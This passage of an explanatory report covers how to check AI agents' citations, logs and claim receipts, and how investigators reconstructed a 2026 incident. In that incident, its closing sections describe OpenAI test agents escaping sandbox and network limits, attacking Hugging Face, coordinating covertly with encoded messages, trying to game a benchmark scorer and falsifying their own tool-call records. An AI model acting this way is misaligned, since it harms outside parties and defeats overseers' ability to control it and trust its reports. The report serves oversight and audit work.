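| The source exists | Yes, by requesting the address | Whether the agent ever saw the page |
| The agent opened it | Yes, if the log separates searches from opened pages | Whether the relevant part reached the model, and what it says |
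| The passage supports the claim | Partly. A program can compare quotations and numbers, but other claims need a model or a person | Whether the rest of the page says something different |
| The agent relied on it | Only in part from the log. A proper test requires reruns | Whether the source is correct |

**Existence.** A program can request each cited web address and check whether a page loads. If none does, the agent may have invented the address, or the publisher may have removed the page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) presents a tool called urlhealth that also looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. A missing copy is weaker evidence that the agent invented the address, since the archive doesn't hold every page. The tool doesn't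 use a language model, so running it on every citation takes little compute.

**Opening.** OpenAI's web search tool logs a search, the opening of a page and a search within a page as different actions, which is the distinction this check needs. Some systems use a looser rule. *Wayfinder* (2026), which learns from an agent's citations where to search next, keeps a document only if it meets this condition:

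verified = [the agent cited it] ∧ [it appears in the output of some tool call]

This removes invented sources. But if a company applied the same rule to web searches, a page would pass just by appearing in the results. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, applies a stricter rule to tasks that require source links, checking that the cited pages appear in the agent's browsing history.

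The stricter rule, which accepts only documents the model opened, would reject most citations from some current models. In 65 reports by GPT-5.6 Luna, Singha Roy and colleagues found that the model had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19%. Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458, or 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, so it could easily miss a qualification further down the page.

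A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the agent opened the page either. Anthropic's search tool supplies up to 150 characters of cited text with each citation, which is enough to quote an exchange rate.

The checker should look for the cited passage in the text that reached the model, because a fetch call in the log doesn't prove that the model saw the passage. When a fetch fails, Anthropic's system still returns the status code for success and puts the error in the body of the reply, so a checker that read only the status code would count the page as opened. The fetch tool can also cut off a long page, and in its newer version the model can write code that filters the page before reading it.

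Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is partly mechanical. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a system that reviews agents' runs and checks each piece of evidence before using it. If a claim gives an exact value, a program compares it with the value in the source. For example, a claim that a lookup returned $200 fails if the log shows $250. If the claim requires interpretation, the system sends only the claim and the cited passage to a separate model call, so that earlier reasoning can't affect the verdict. If the system can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.

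The researchers tested the whole system on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs, with a planted fault in one run of each pair and a clean version as the other. The system caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The researchers chose the faults themselves, and the result doesn't measure the support check on its own. The way the system divides the work still makes sense for citations, since comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model.

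A checker that reads only the cited passage can't detect what the agent left out. Singha Roy and colleagues describe conclusions that were supported by the cited documents but omitted limits stated in them. To find these omissions, they had one model search all the cited documents for evidence for each claim and another search for evidence against it. This is excessive for checking an exchange rate but reasonable for a report that someone will use to make a decision.

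The order of events in the log can show that the agent didn't rely on a source it cited. If the agent posted invoice 7 at 02:14 and opened the bank's page at 02:40 while writing its summary, the page can't have influenced the posting, even if it shows the same rate the agent used. A program can catch this by comparing the times.

However, the log can't prove that the agent relied on a page it opened, because the model may have used a figure from its training data instead. To test this, the company would have to rerun the agent several times with the original figure on the page and several times with a different one, then compare the answers.

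### The invoice agent's exchange rate

The sample citation fails the check that the agent opened the page it cites. The log shows that call 105 was a web search, and no logged call opened the central bank's page. The citation looks complete, and the page exists and states a rate, but the agent could truthfully have said only that it took the rate from a search snippet.

This doesn't establish that the rate was wrong, so the team still has to compare it with the page. Suppose the page gave 1.1574 dollars per euro for that day, and the snippet was out of date. The correct conversion was then

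1 ÷ 1.1574 ≈ 0.864 euros per dollar

and invoice 7, for $1,180, should have come to €1,019.52 instead of €1,014.80. A reviewer who checked only that the address worked would have found an official page with an exchange rate on it and might have approved the summary.

Mechanical comparison can also fail to match a correct figure. In the example, the page quotes dollars per euro, so a program searching it for "0.86" would find nothing even if the agent's rate were correct. The agent should cite the figure as it appears on the page and leave the conversion to ordinary code.

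The company could avoid most of these problems by having the harness fetch the rate each night and supply it to the posting tool, so that the agent doesn't choose the rate. This works for a single known fact, but an agent that researches open questions has to choose its own sources.

### Binding the claim, the source and the run together

A citation and a log can both be genuine and still not match the summary. Suppose the agent had opened the bank's page and written "I used yesterday's rate", with a correct citation, and someone then changed "yesterday's" to "today's" in the summary. The citation would still lead to a real passage on a page the agent opened, and the log would be unchanged. A software fault could cause a similar mismatch by attaching Tuesday's citation to Thursday's summary.

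Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that makes such mismatches detectable. Basu's receipts, described earlier, each cover one tool call. These cover one claim, and tie it to its source and to the run that produced it. The harness builds a receipt in four steps:

1. It records every step of the run in order, up to and including the answer, and computes a fingerprint of the whole sequence.
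2. It records where the claim appears in the answer, as an event number, a field and the positions of the first and last characters.
3. It records the source document, the position of the supporting passage, its exact words and their fingerprint. It also records which version of the document the agent saw and whether the agent had permission to read it.
4. It combines all of this into one fingerprint.

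Leaving out a fixed label at the start, the formula is

D = H(E ‖ h ‖ a ‖ R ‖ M)

H and ‖ mean the same as in a hash chain. E is the fingerprint of the run's steps, h the fingerprint of the claim, a the claim's position in the answer, and R the fingerprint of the source references. M is the fingerprint of a manifest, a list that identifies the run and the versions of its documents.

To check a receipt, a program extracts the text at position a from the recorded answer and compares it with the claim. It then rereads the passage in the stored copy of the document, recomputes the fingerprints and compares the result with D. The first comparison fails if someone has changed "yesterday's" to "today's", and the second fails if the source reference comes from another night.

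The stored copy is essential here because the bank's page changes daily. In a test with documents that changed over time, the system rejected 189 of 190 citations to outdated versions.

### What the receipts caught

Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions in valid receipts, 128 of each of ten kinds. They swapped claims, passages, document versions and whole runs, changing one connection at a time. The check detected 1,275 (99.6%). It should have detected them all, since any swap changes a fingerprint or a position. The paper doesn't explain the five misses.

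When the researchers moved a claim to a place where it didn't belong, a simpler record, with the citation and log stored separately, exposed the swap 18% of the time. Adding a shared run identifier to both raised this only to 23%, while the full receipt reached 99%. The run identifier did catch 95% of swaps between runs. The invoice company could therefore get much of the protection against mixing up two nights by adding the run identifier to each citation, but it would need something like the claim's position to detect an edited sentence.

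In another test, the researchers altered each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, for example by changing a quotation, reordering the steps or deleting the evidence. The program rejected all 144 altered receipts.

In another test, the program accepted all 16 claims that shared many words with the cited passage but that the passage didn't support. The program counts a claim as supported if the passage contains the claim's text or at least half of its words. For example, the claim "The central bank's rate was 0.86 euros per dollar" passes against a passage that is identical except for a rate of 0.91, because eight of the nine words that the rule counts are the same.

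A stricter version, the conflict-aware guard, also requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. It rejects the claim if the claim and passage contain conflicting words from a fixed list, such as "opened" and "closed". To compare the two rules, two people independently labelled 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled their disagreements. Judging by the rates, the passage supported the claim in half the pairs.

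| Method | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt is intact | 99.0% | 93.8% | 0.6762 |
| Word overlap | 88.5% | 32.3% | 0.8019 |
| Language model as judge | 88.5% | 12.0% | 0.8831 |
| Conflict-aware guard | 85.4% | 7.3% | 0.8865 |

F1 combines the share of accepted claims that were supported with the share of supported claims that the method accepted. A perfect method scores 1.

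The first row shows why an intact receipt is no evidence that a claim is supported. An auditor who trusted every intact receipt would have accepted 180 of the 192 unsupported claims. A receipt preserves the link between a claim and a passage even when the passage doesn't support the claim.

The guard's F1 is nearly the same as the language model's, and it takes a fraction of a millisecond per pair, compared with 0.73 seconds for the model. However, it rejects about one supported claim in seven. If 100 of 1,000 claims lacked support, it would correctly reject about 93 of them and wrongly reject about 131 supported ones. It would also reject the correct rate of 0.864 if the cited passage contained only 1.1574. It is therefore better suited to selecting citations for a person to read than to blocking a summary automatically.

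Receipts also don't make an agent more careful. When they were added to a working agent in a test, task success stayed at 71.4% and the acceptance rate for unsupported claims stayed at 28.8%. Adding the guard as well reduced the acceptance rate to 7.5% and left task success roughly unchanged. Each receipt is about 1.9 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to check.

These results come from the system's designers, and an outsider can rerun only one example from the published files, a run with two events. An outsider can assess the formula and the comparison with separately stored records more easily than the exact percentages.

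### Trust in the recorder

The design assumes that the harness records the run accurately. If a harness logged false information, as aider did in Dai and colleagues' test, the fingerprints in its receipts would still all match. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest signed logs or special hardware for operators who need evidence that the tool results are authentic.

The formula also has no secret key, so the receipts need a witness, as a hash chain does. The company's audit firm could be the witness and store D on the night of the run.

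These checks miss any claim that has no receipt. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) address a similar problem in agent tests by registering every planned run in advance. Their program checks separately whether the evidence is sufficient for a claim and whether the records cover every registered run. When they withheld the final receipt for one of 30 runs, the program reported the coverage as inconclusive. The invoice company could likewise list the facts every summary must contain, including the exchange rate, and have the harness flag any that lack a citation.

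## How accurate agents' citations are

A receipt ties a claim to its source, but it doesn't show how often the sources an agent cites support what it writes. Researchers have measured this mainly on research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations.

### Precision and recall on ten claims

Suppose the company has such an agent look into a possible new supplier, and its report makes ten factual claims that each need a source. A clerk checks them all:

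| What the clerk finds | Claims | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page that supports the claim | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two pages that each support it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A real page that doesn't support it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A dead link to a page that once existed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An invented address | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No citation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their citations, out of all the claims that need a source:

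precision = 6 ÷ 9 ≈ 67%

recall = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

Both measures come from two 2023 papers, Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark and Liu and colleagues' study of AI search engines.

An agent can raise its precision by citing less. If it deleted the three bad citations, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 50%, and the company would have five claims with no source to check. Precision also depends on how the checker treats pages it can't read. If it skips the dead link and the invented address, the same report's precision is 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.

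Benchmarks apply these definitions with different strictness. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives a claim a recall score of zero if it needs a citation and has none. Its precision test is lenient, because a citation passes even if it supports only some of the claim's key points.

### Invented addresses and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which introduced the link checker urlhealth, also measured how often cited URLs fail. Ten models, mostly from 2025, cited 23,269 URLs in answers to 100 research questions (the abstract gives a larger total). Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the URLs failed to load, and between 3.0% and 13.3% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so the model probably invented those.

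The proportion of failed addresses that were invented, rather than dead, differs by product. About 10.1% of the addresses cited by OpenAI's research agent failed, but about two thirds of those were dead pages that had once existed. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy. The paper calls its rates of invention lower bounds, but this is doubtful because the archive has gaps, so some real pages may have been counted as invented.

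In a larger test, three models answered experts' questions and cited 168,021 web addresses, of which 8.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

These errors are easy to reduce. When the researchers let the models call urlhealth while writing, failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. urlhealth also couldn't classify 10 to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocks automated visitors or charges for access. It checks only whether a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any page that loads.

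### Real pages that don't support the claim

Large benchmarks use an AI judge to decide whether a page supports a claim. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts write 100 research tasks in 22 fields. A model then extracted every cited statement from the agents' reports, merged repeats, read each cited page and decided whether it supported the statement. The four dedicated research agents scored between 78.0% and 90.2% for citation accuracy. Gemini's agent produced the most supported statements, about 111 per report, or roughly 11,000 in all. The experiment with human experts tested a separate score for report quality, so it didn't check the model's verdicts on citations. The benchmark also leaves out statements without a citation, so it measures precision but not recall.

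In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Some were debate questions, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 compared the statements in each answer with every source the system had listed, which took about 80,000 judgements. Checking every listed source can reveal when a system cited the wrong page even though a better one was on its list. On 100 judgements that people also made, GPT-5's correlated only moderately with theirs (0.62). The researchers left out pages they couldn't read, which were about 15% of the addresses.

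Three companies' research agents appear in both studies, with very different results:

| Research agent | Citations that support the claim, Du and colleagues | The same, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |

OpenAI's agent came last of the three in one study and first in the other. The studies used different questions and judges, and probably different product versions, so neither column is a reliable ranking. *DeepTRACE* also gives Gemini's score as 40.3% in its text, ten points below the figure in its results table. It reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports had no support from any listed source, which is hard to reconcile with the same reports containing about six citations each, more than half of them accurate.

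A product's search mode can affect its citation score as much as its model does. GPT-5's citation score was 79.1% in OpenAI's research mode and 31.4% in its ordinary search mode.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separately checked whether each citation's link opens, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether it supports the specific facts in the claim. An AI judge made the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it. The table shows six of the 14 models tested.

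| Model | Link opens | Right subject | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks a few links and glances at the pages would approve most of these citations, including many that don't support the claim.

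The paper describes 130 questions, but the sample may be smaller. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 attempts but consistent with 30. GPT-5 Mini's reports contained 1,272 cited passages, the most of any model.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. When they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think models confuse facts when they have to combine many passages. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A report with long passages and few citations would score badly even if each citation supported the sentence next to it.

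Newer models still draw conclusions that their sources don't fully support. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues used the AI judge described earlier to score 5,674 conclusions from seven systems. Their test for overstatement is stricter than an ordinary check for support. On the largest of their four question sets, GPT-5.6 Sol overstated 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 52%, Claude Sonnet 5 60%, and Gemini's research agent 93%. Most of these overstatements were moderate. Sol severely overstated 2% of its conclusions, and Gemini's agent 35%.

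Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system the correlation between the number of documents and overstatement was only 0.03. The pattern may therefore reflect how each system writes rather than how much it reads. Onweller and colleagues changed the amount of research deliberately, so this doesn't refute their findings, but it is a reason to repeat their experiment with current models.

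Each study used its own questions, judge and definition of support, so these figures can't show whether citations improved between 2025 and 2026.

### Where citations go missing

Many research agents are really several agents. One summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. A reference can get lost at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, located these losses by comparing sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. An AI judge asked four questions in order and stopped at the first "no":

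1. Does the material the agent received support the sentence? If not, the agent made something up.
2. Does the supporting material have citations of its own? If not, the agent relied on unsourced notes.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the agent dropped it.
4. Do the sentence's citations cover everything it says? If not, the agent passed on only some of them.

The researchers applied this to three open-source systems on 20 tasks, with up to about 200 sentences per agent. Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that combined all the results of a search had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

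The orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content. The rest were citation mistakes, where the orchestrator had material that supported the sentence but didn't give the reader a usable reference to it. A system with a low recall score can therefore invent less than the score suggests.

Two simple changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, without reducing report quality. The researchers told the orchestrator not to use unsourced information, and they gave it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because they were measured by an AI judge that agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

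### Audits by people

In the largest human audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did much worse than the other three, mostly because of its sourcing.

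The 31% combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it can't be compared directly with precision or recall. It is also a percentage of answers, so an answer with several good attributions still counts towards it if one is bad. The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their work, but their journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misreported it.

Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, an automated tool for checking citations in medical answers, and had doctors verify a sample of its verdicts. Their audit covered 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4o with web search did best of the seven models, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. All the models in both audits are now out of date.

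In the 2026 benchmarks, people have mostly checked the AI judge on small samples, such as the 50 sentences in Hirsch and colleagues' study. An audit of current agents as large as the broadcasters' would be more convincing than another automated benchmark.

### Did the agent use the source it cites?

A model can answer from its training data and cite a page it didn't rely on. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

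One way to test the causal part is to remove the source and run the agent again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses the result as a score for a document d and a claim c:

score = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

Suppose the invoice agent gives a rate of 0.86 in 19 of 20 runs with the central bank's page and in 18 of 20 runs without it. The score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the page made hardly any difference. A low score can be misleading when two pages contain the same rate, because the agent can still find the rate after the company removes one of them. Changing the rate on both pages, as in the earlier rerun test, avoids this problem.

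Wallat and colleagues used a different test, in which words from the model's answer are planted where they don't belong:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage for the same statement, it may be matching words instead of using the evidence.

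The model was Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the words were in a random document, 57% when they were in a relevant document it had not cited before, and 55% when they were in one it had cited for something else. These percentages include only runs in which the model repeated its earlier statement.

The 57% comes from a single model and measures how often planted words led to a citation, so it doesn't show how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The figure often appears without that context. *The Deterministic Horizon*, for example, cites it as the share of citations in current systems that can be post-rationalized.

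*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test and added a control it had lacked, a run without the planted words. In one example, a small model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the correct article was still available.

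The control, which had no planted words, matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. Without planted words, the model cited such a document somewhere in its answer every time, because the researchers had chosen documents it already cited. With them it did so in 79 to 90% of cases, so that high rate is not evidence that planting attracts citations. The researchers therefore also made a count limited to citations attached to the statement in question. By this count, planting words in a retrieved but uncited passage moved the citation in 9.1 to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

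Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than that model, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense because the reward depended on the answer, not on whether the agent cited the right passage. The experiment could reliably have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the moved citations. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it could be following instructions. They didn't check the cases by hand to see which explanation fits better. Their model has only 7 billion parameters, and they turned off the agents' own searches so that every model saw the same passages. The test shows that a few words can redirect a citation, but how often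 this happens with a current agent that does its own research is unknown.

### Fewer false claims, or more convincing ones?

Supporters of a citation requirement argue that it makes a model look for evidence and gives a checker something to verify. Critics worry that it mainly makes false claims look well researched. Experiments support parts of both arguments.

The favourable evidence is mostly about whether sources support the claims that cite them. Singha Roy and colleagues more than halved Sonnet 5's overstatements by giving it a stricter instruction and the full text of its sources, and Hirsch and colleagues' changes improved both precision and recall. An older experiment suggests that citations also help a system decide when not to answer. In 2022 Menick and colleagues trained a DeepMind model, GopherCite, to support its answers with exact quotations. Human raters judged 80% of its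 answers to a set of factual questions high quality, and 90% once it could decline the third of questions it was least sure about. But Menick and colleagues pointed out that a claim supported by a quotation can still be false, because sources can be wrong.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring citations on the accuracy of an agent's claims. Researchers would have to give one agent the same questions with and without requiring citations, then compare the number of false claims. Onweller and colleagues' results show only that agents with strict instructions on citation format still often cited pages that didn't support their claims.

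The evidence that citations persuade readers is more direct. In a randomised experiment on AI search, Li and Aral (2025) found that links and citations increased people's trust in the answers even when the links were wrong or invented. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even randomly chosen ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so some may have done so because they were already suspicious.

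Few ordinary readers open the sources an AI cites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had such a summary. People looking up something trivial have little reason to check, and an accountant approving payments should be more careful, but the finance team still shouldn't count on a busy reader to notice a bad citation.

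Requiring citations can therefore improve an agent's reports but make the remaining errors harder to notice. This is less of a problem if a program runs the four checks described earlier on every citation before anyone reads the summary. If nobody checks the citations, the company may be worse off than with an unsourced summary that readers distrust.

### Actions the report never mentions

Precision and recall cover only what the agent wrote. If the agent did something and left it out of the report, there is no claim to cite and neither score changes. For example, the agent Ash left two programs running and did not mention them in its report on its file monitor, so even a citation for every sentence would not have revealed them.

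An agent can improve its recall by leaving an action it can't document out of its report. If the agent that researched the supplier had dropped its two uncited claims, its recall would have risen from 50% (5 of 10) to 63% (5 of 8).

The summary from the night the agent posted invoice 23 twice could likewise have perfect citations for the exchange rate and the number of posting calls. But it doesn't mention the error, so the finance team can find the duplicate posting only in the trace or the ledger.

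## What logs showed investigators in the 2026 incidents

When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had a closing summary to check. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, at first saw only an unknown intruder. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't yet know that the transcripts recorded a break-in. Several groups later reconstructed the attack from different records, and their accounts differ on the number of agents involved and the agents' goals.

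The attack on Hugging Face began with an OpenAI test of models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions. They took over a sandbox, an isolated machine for running code, at another company and attacked Hugging Face from it.

### Reconstructing the attack from outside

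Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. A detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to the timeline's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The recovered actions date from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

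Most of this came from the sandbox, where Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs while shutting the intruders out. Staff worked out which shell commands and benchmark submissions the entries represented, then matched them with the platform's own logs. The sandbox logs recorded what the agents had tried, and the platform's logs helped establish what had reached Hugging Face. The finance team matched its trace with its ledger in a similar way, but it also had a list of the invoices the agent should have posted, and no such list exists for an intruder.

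Hugging Face's own logs would have shown far less. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the consultancy noze counts 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July. Those 4,914 actions, more than a quarter of the total, came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the platform could have recorded few of them.

Hugging Face had too many log entries to analyse by hand, so it tried commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the work, because a log full of attack commands looks much like a request for help with an attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that this approach kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. Companies that plan to use a model for this work should test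 beforehand whether its filters block such logs.

Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded their messages. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a search after decoding, according to noze. The company deciphered most, but not all, of the encoded material. It recovered only some of the sandbox logs, so nobody can tell from its timeline how many actions are missing.

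Even the clear parts of the log needed careful reading. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told the magazine that every destructive request the agents sent to the cloud service was a dry run, with the setting `DryRun=True`. A log that recorded tool names without arguments would have made those requests look like real destructive actions.

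Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark and its solutions. The intrusion reached further, as Dubach stresses in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, because the agents also gained administrator access to several internal clusters and could change source code. The company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published software packages still had the expected fingerprints. The matching fingerprints are stronger evidence than the absence of suspicious log entries, because checking them doesn't depend on having a complete log.

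Dubach notes that Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the attack lasted. The recovered actions cover about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half days.

### What OpenAI's transcripts added

Stolen credentials connected OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it began investigating a break-in by agents on its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruders had used them. Until then, OpenAI had not realised that the intruders were its own agents.

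Nine days later OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on 16 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

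Investigators had two main sets of records. One was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the models' written reasoning. The other was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

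Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout. If 700 agents took part, the 17,613 actions Hugging Face counted average about 25 per agent. That seems low, since many of the agents ran for days, although some may have contributed only ideas or messages. A low average is consistent with the company's statement that it recovered only part of the logs.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers. Hugging Face instead inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions.

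An agent with either motive might have opened the same five datasets, so Hugging Face couldn't easily have identified the motive from the commands. The investigators could compare many agents' written reasoning with those agents' messages and experiments. Written reasoning doesn't prove what caused an action, but this comparison makes the investigators' account of the motive better supported.

### How complete the transcripts were

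To test whether transcripts were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many of those agents' transcripts had gaps, the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it.

The test worked because the messages and the transcripts were in separate places. It provides less evidence about agents that didn't use this board, because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. Some agents also communicated through other services, though the investigators believe these carried only a small minority of the communication.

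Several gaps remained:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate when things happened.
- Some transcripts ended early, and most lacked small pieces, partly because the agents' containers had been reset.
- OpenAI had replaced the package store on 6 July, after an earlier group of agents overloaded it. By OpenAI's account this erased all the messages those agents had left.

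The replacement was a sensible security measure, but if OpenAI didn't copy the messages first, it should have. The company allowed tests to resume on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

The investigators found clear evidence that some agents had falsified records of their own tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain with a witness wouldn't rule them out either, because it can't show whether a record was true when it entered the log.

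OpenAI told the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. If an outside witness had stored hashes of the transcripts in July, the investigators could have checked whether the transcripts had changed since then.

The investigators also couldn't establish how the attack would have ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. The investigators think some outside process killed them but don't know which. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

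### Relying on a model to read the evidence

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of credits that OpenAI supplied free. The model's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was still too much to check thoroughly.

Wijk and colleagues describe the model that summarized the agents' transcripts as often unreliable. It made errors they didn't catch for some time, and they expect others remain. It often failed to highlight the most important findings. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents seem better intentioned or more impressive than they were.

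GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model ran nearly all the rest. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected any. AI judges make mistakes in ordinary reviews too, but this one may also have been biased towards the agents. Having another company's model review a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check, provided its filters didn't block them.

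The risk is higher for some findings than for others. A program can count messages on the board, and a person can open a transcript and confirm a quotation. A claim about what hundreds of agents generally wanted is much harder to check, because a reader would need to know that the model had chosen representative passages. The investigators think a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but nobody had that time.

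### The dispute over access

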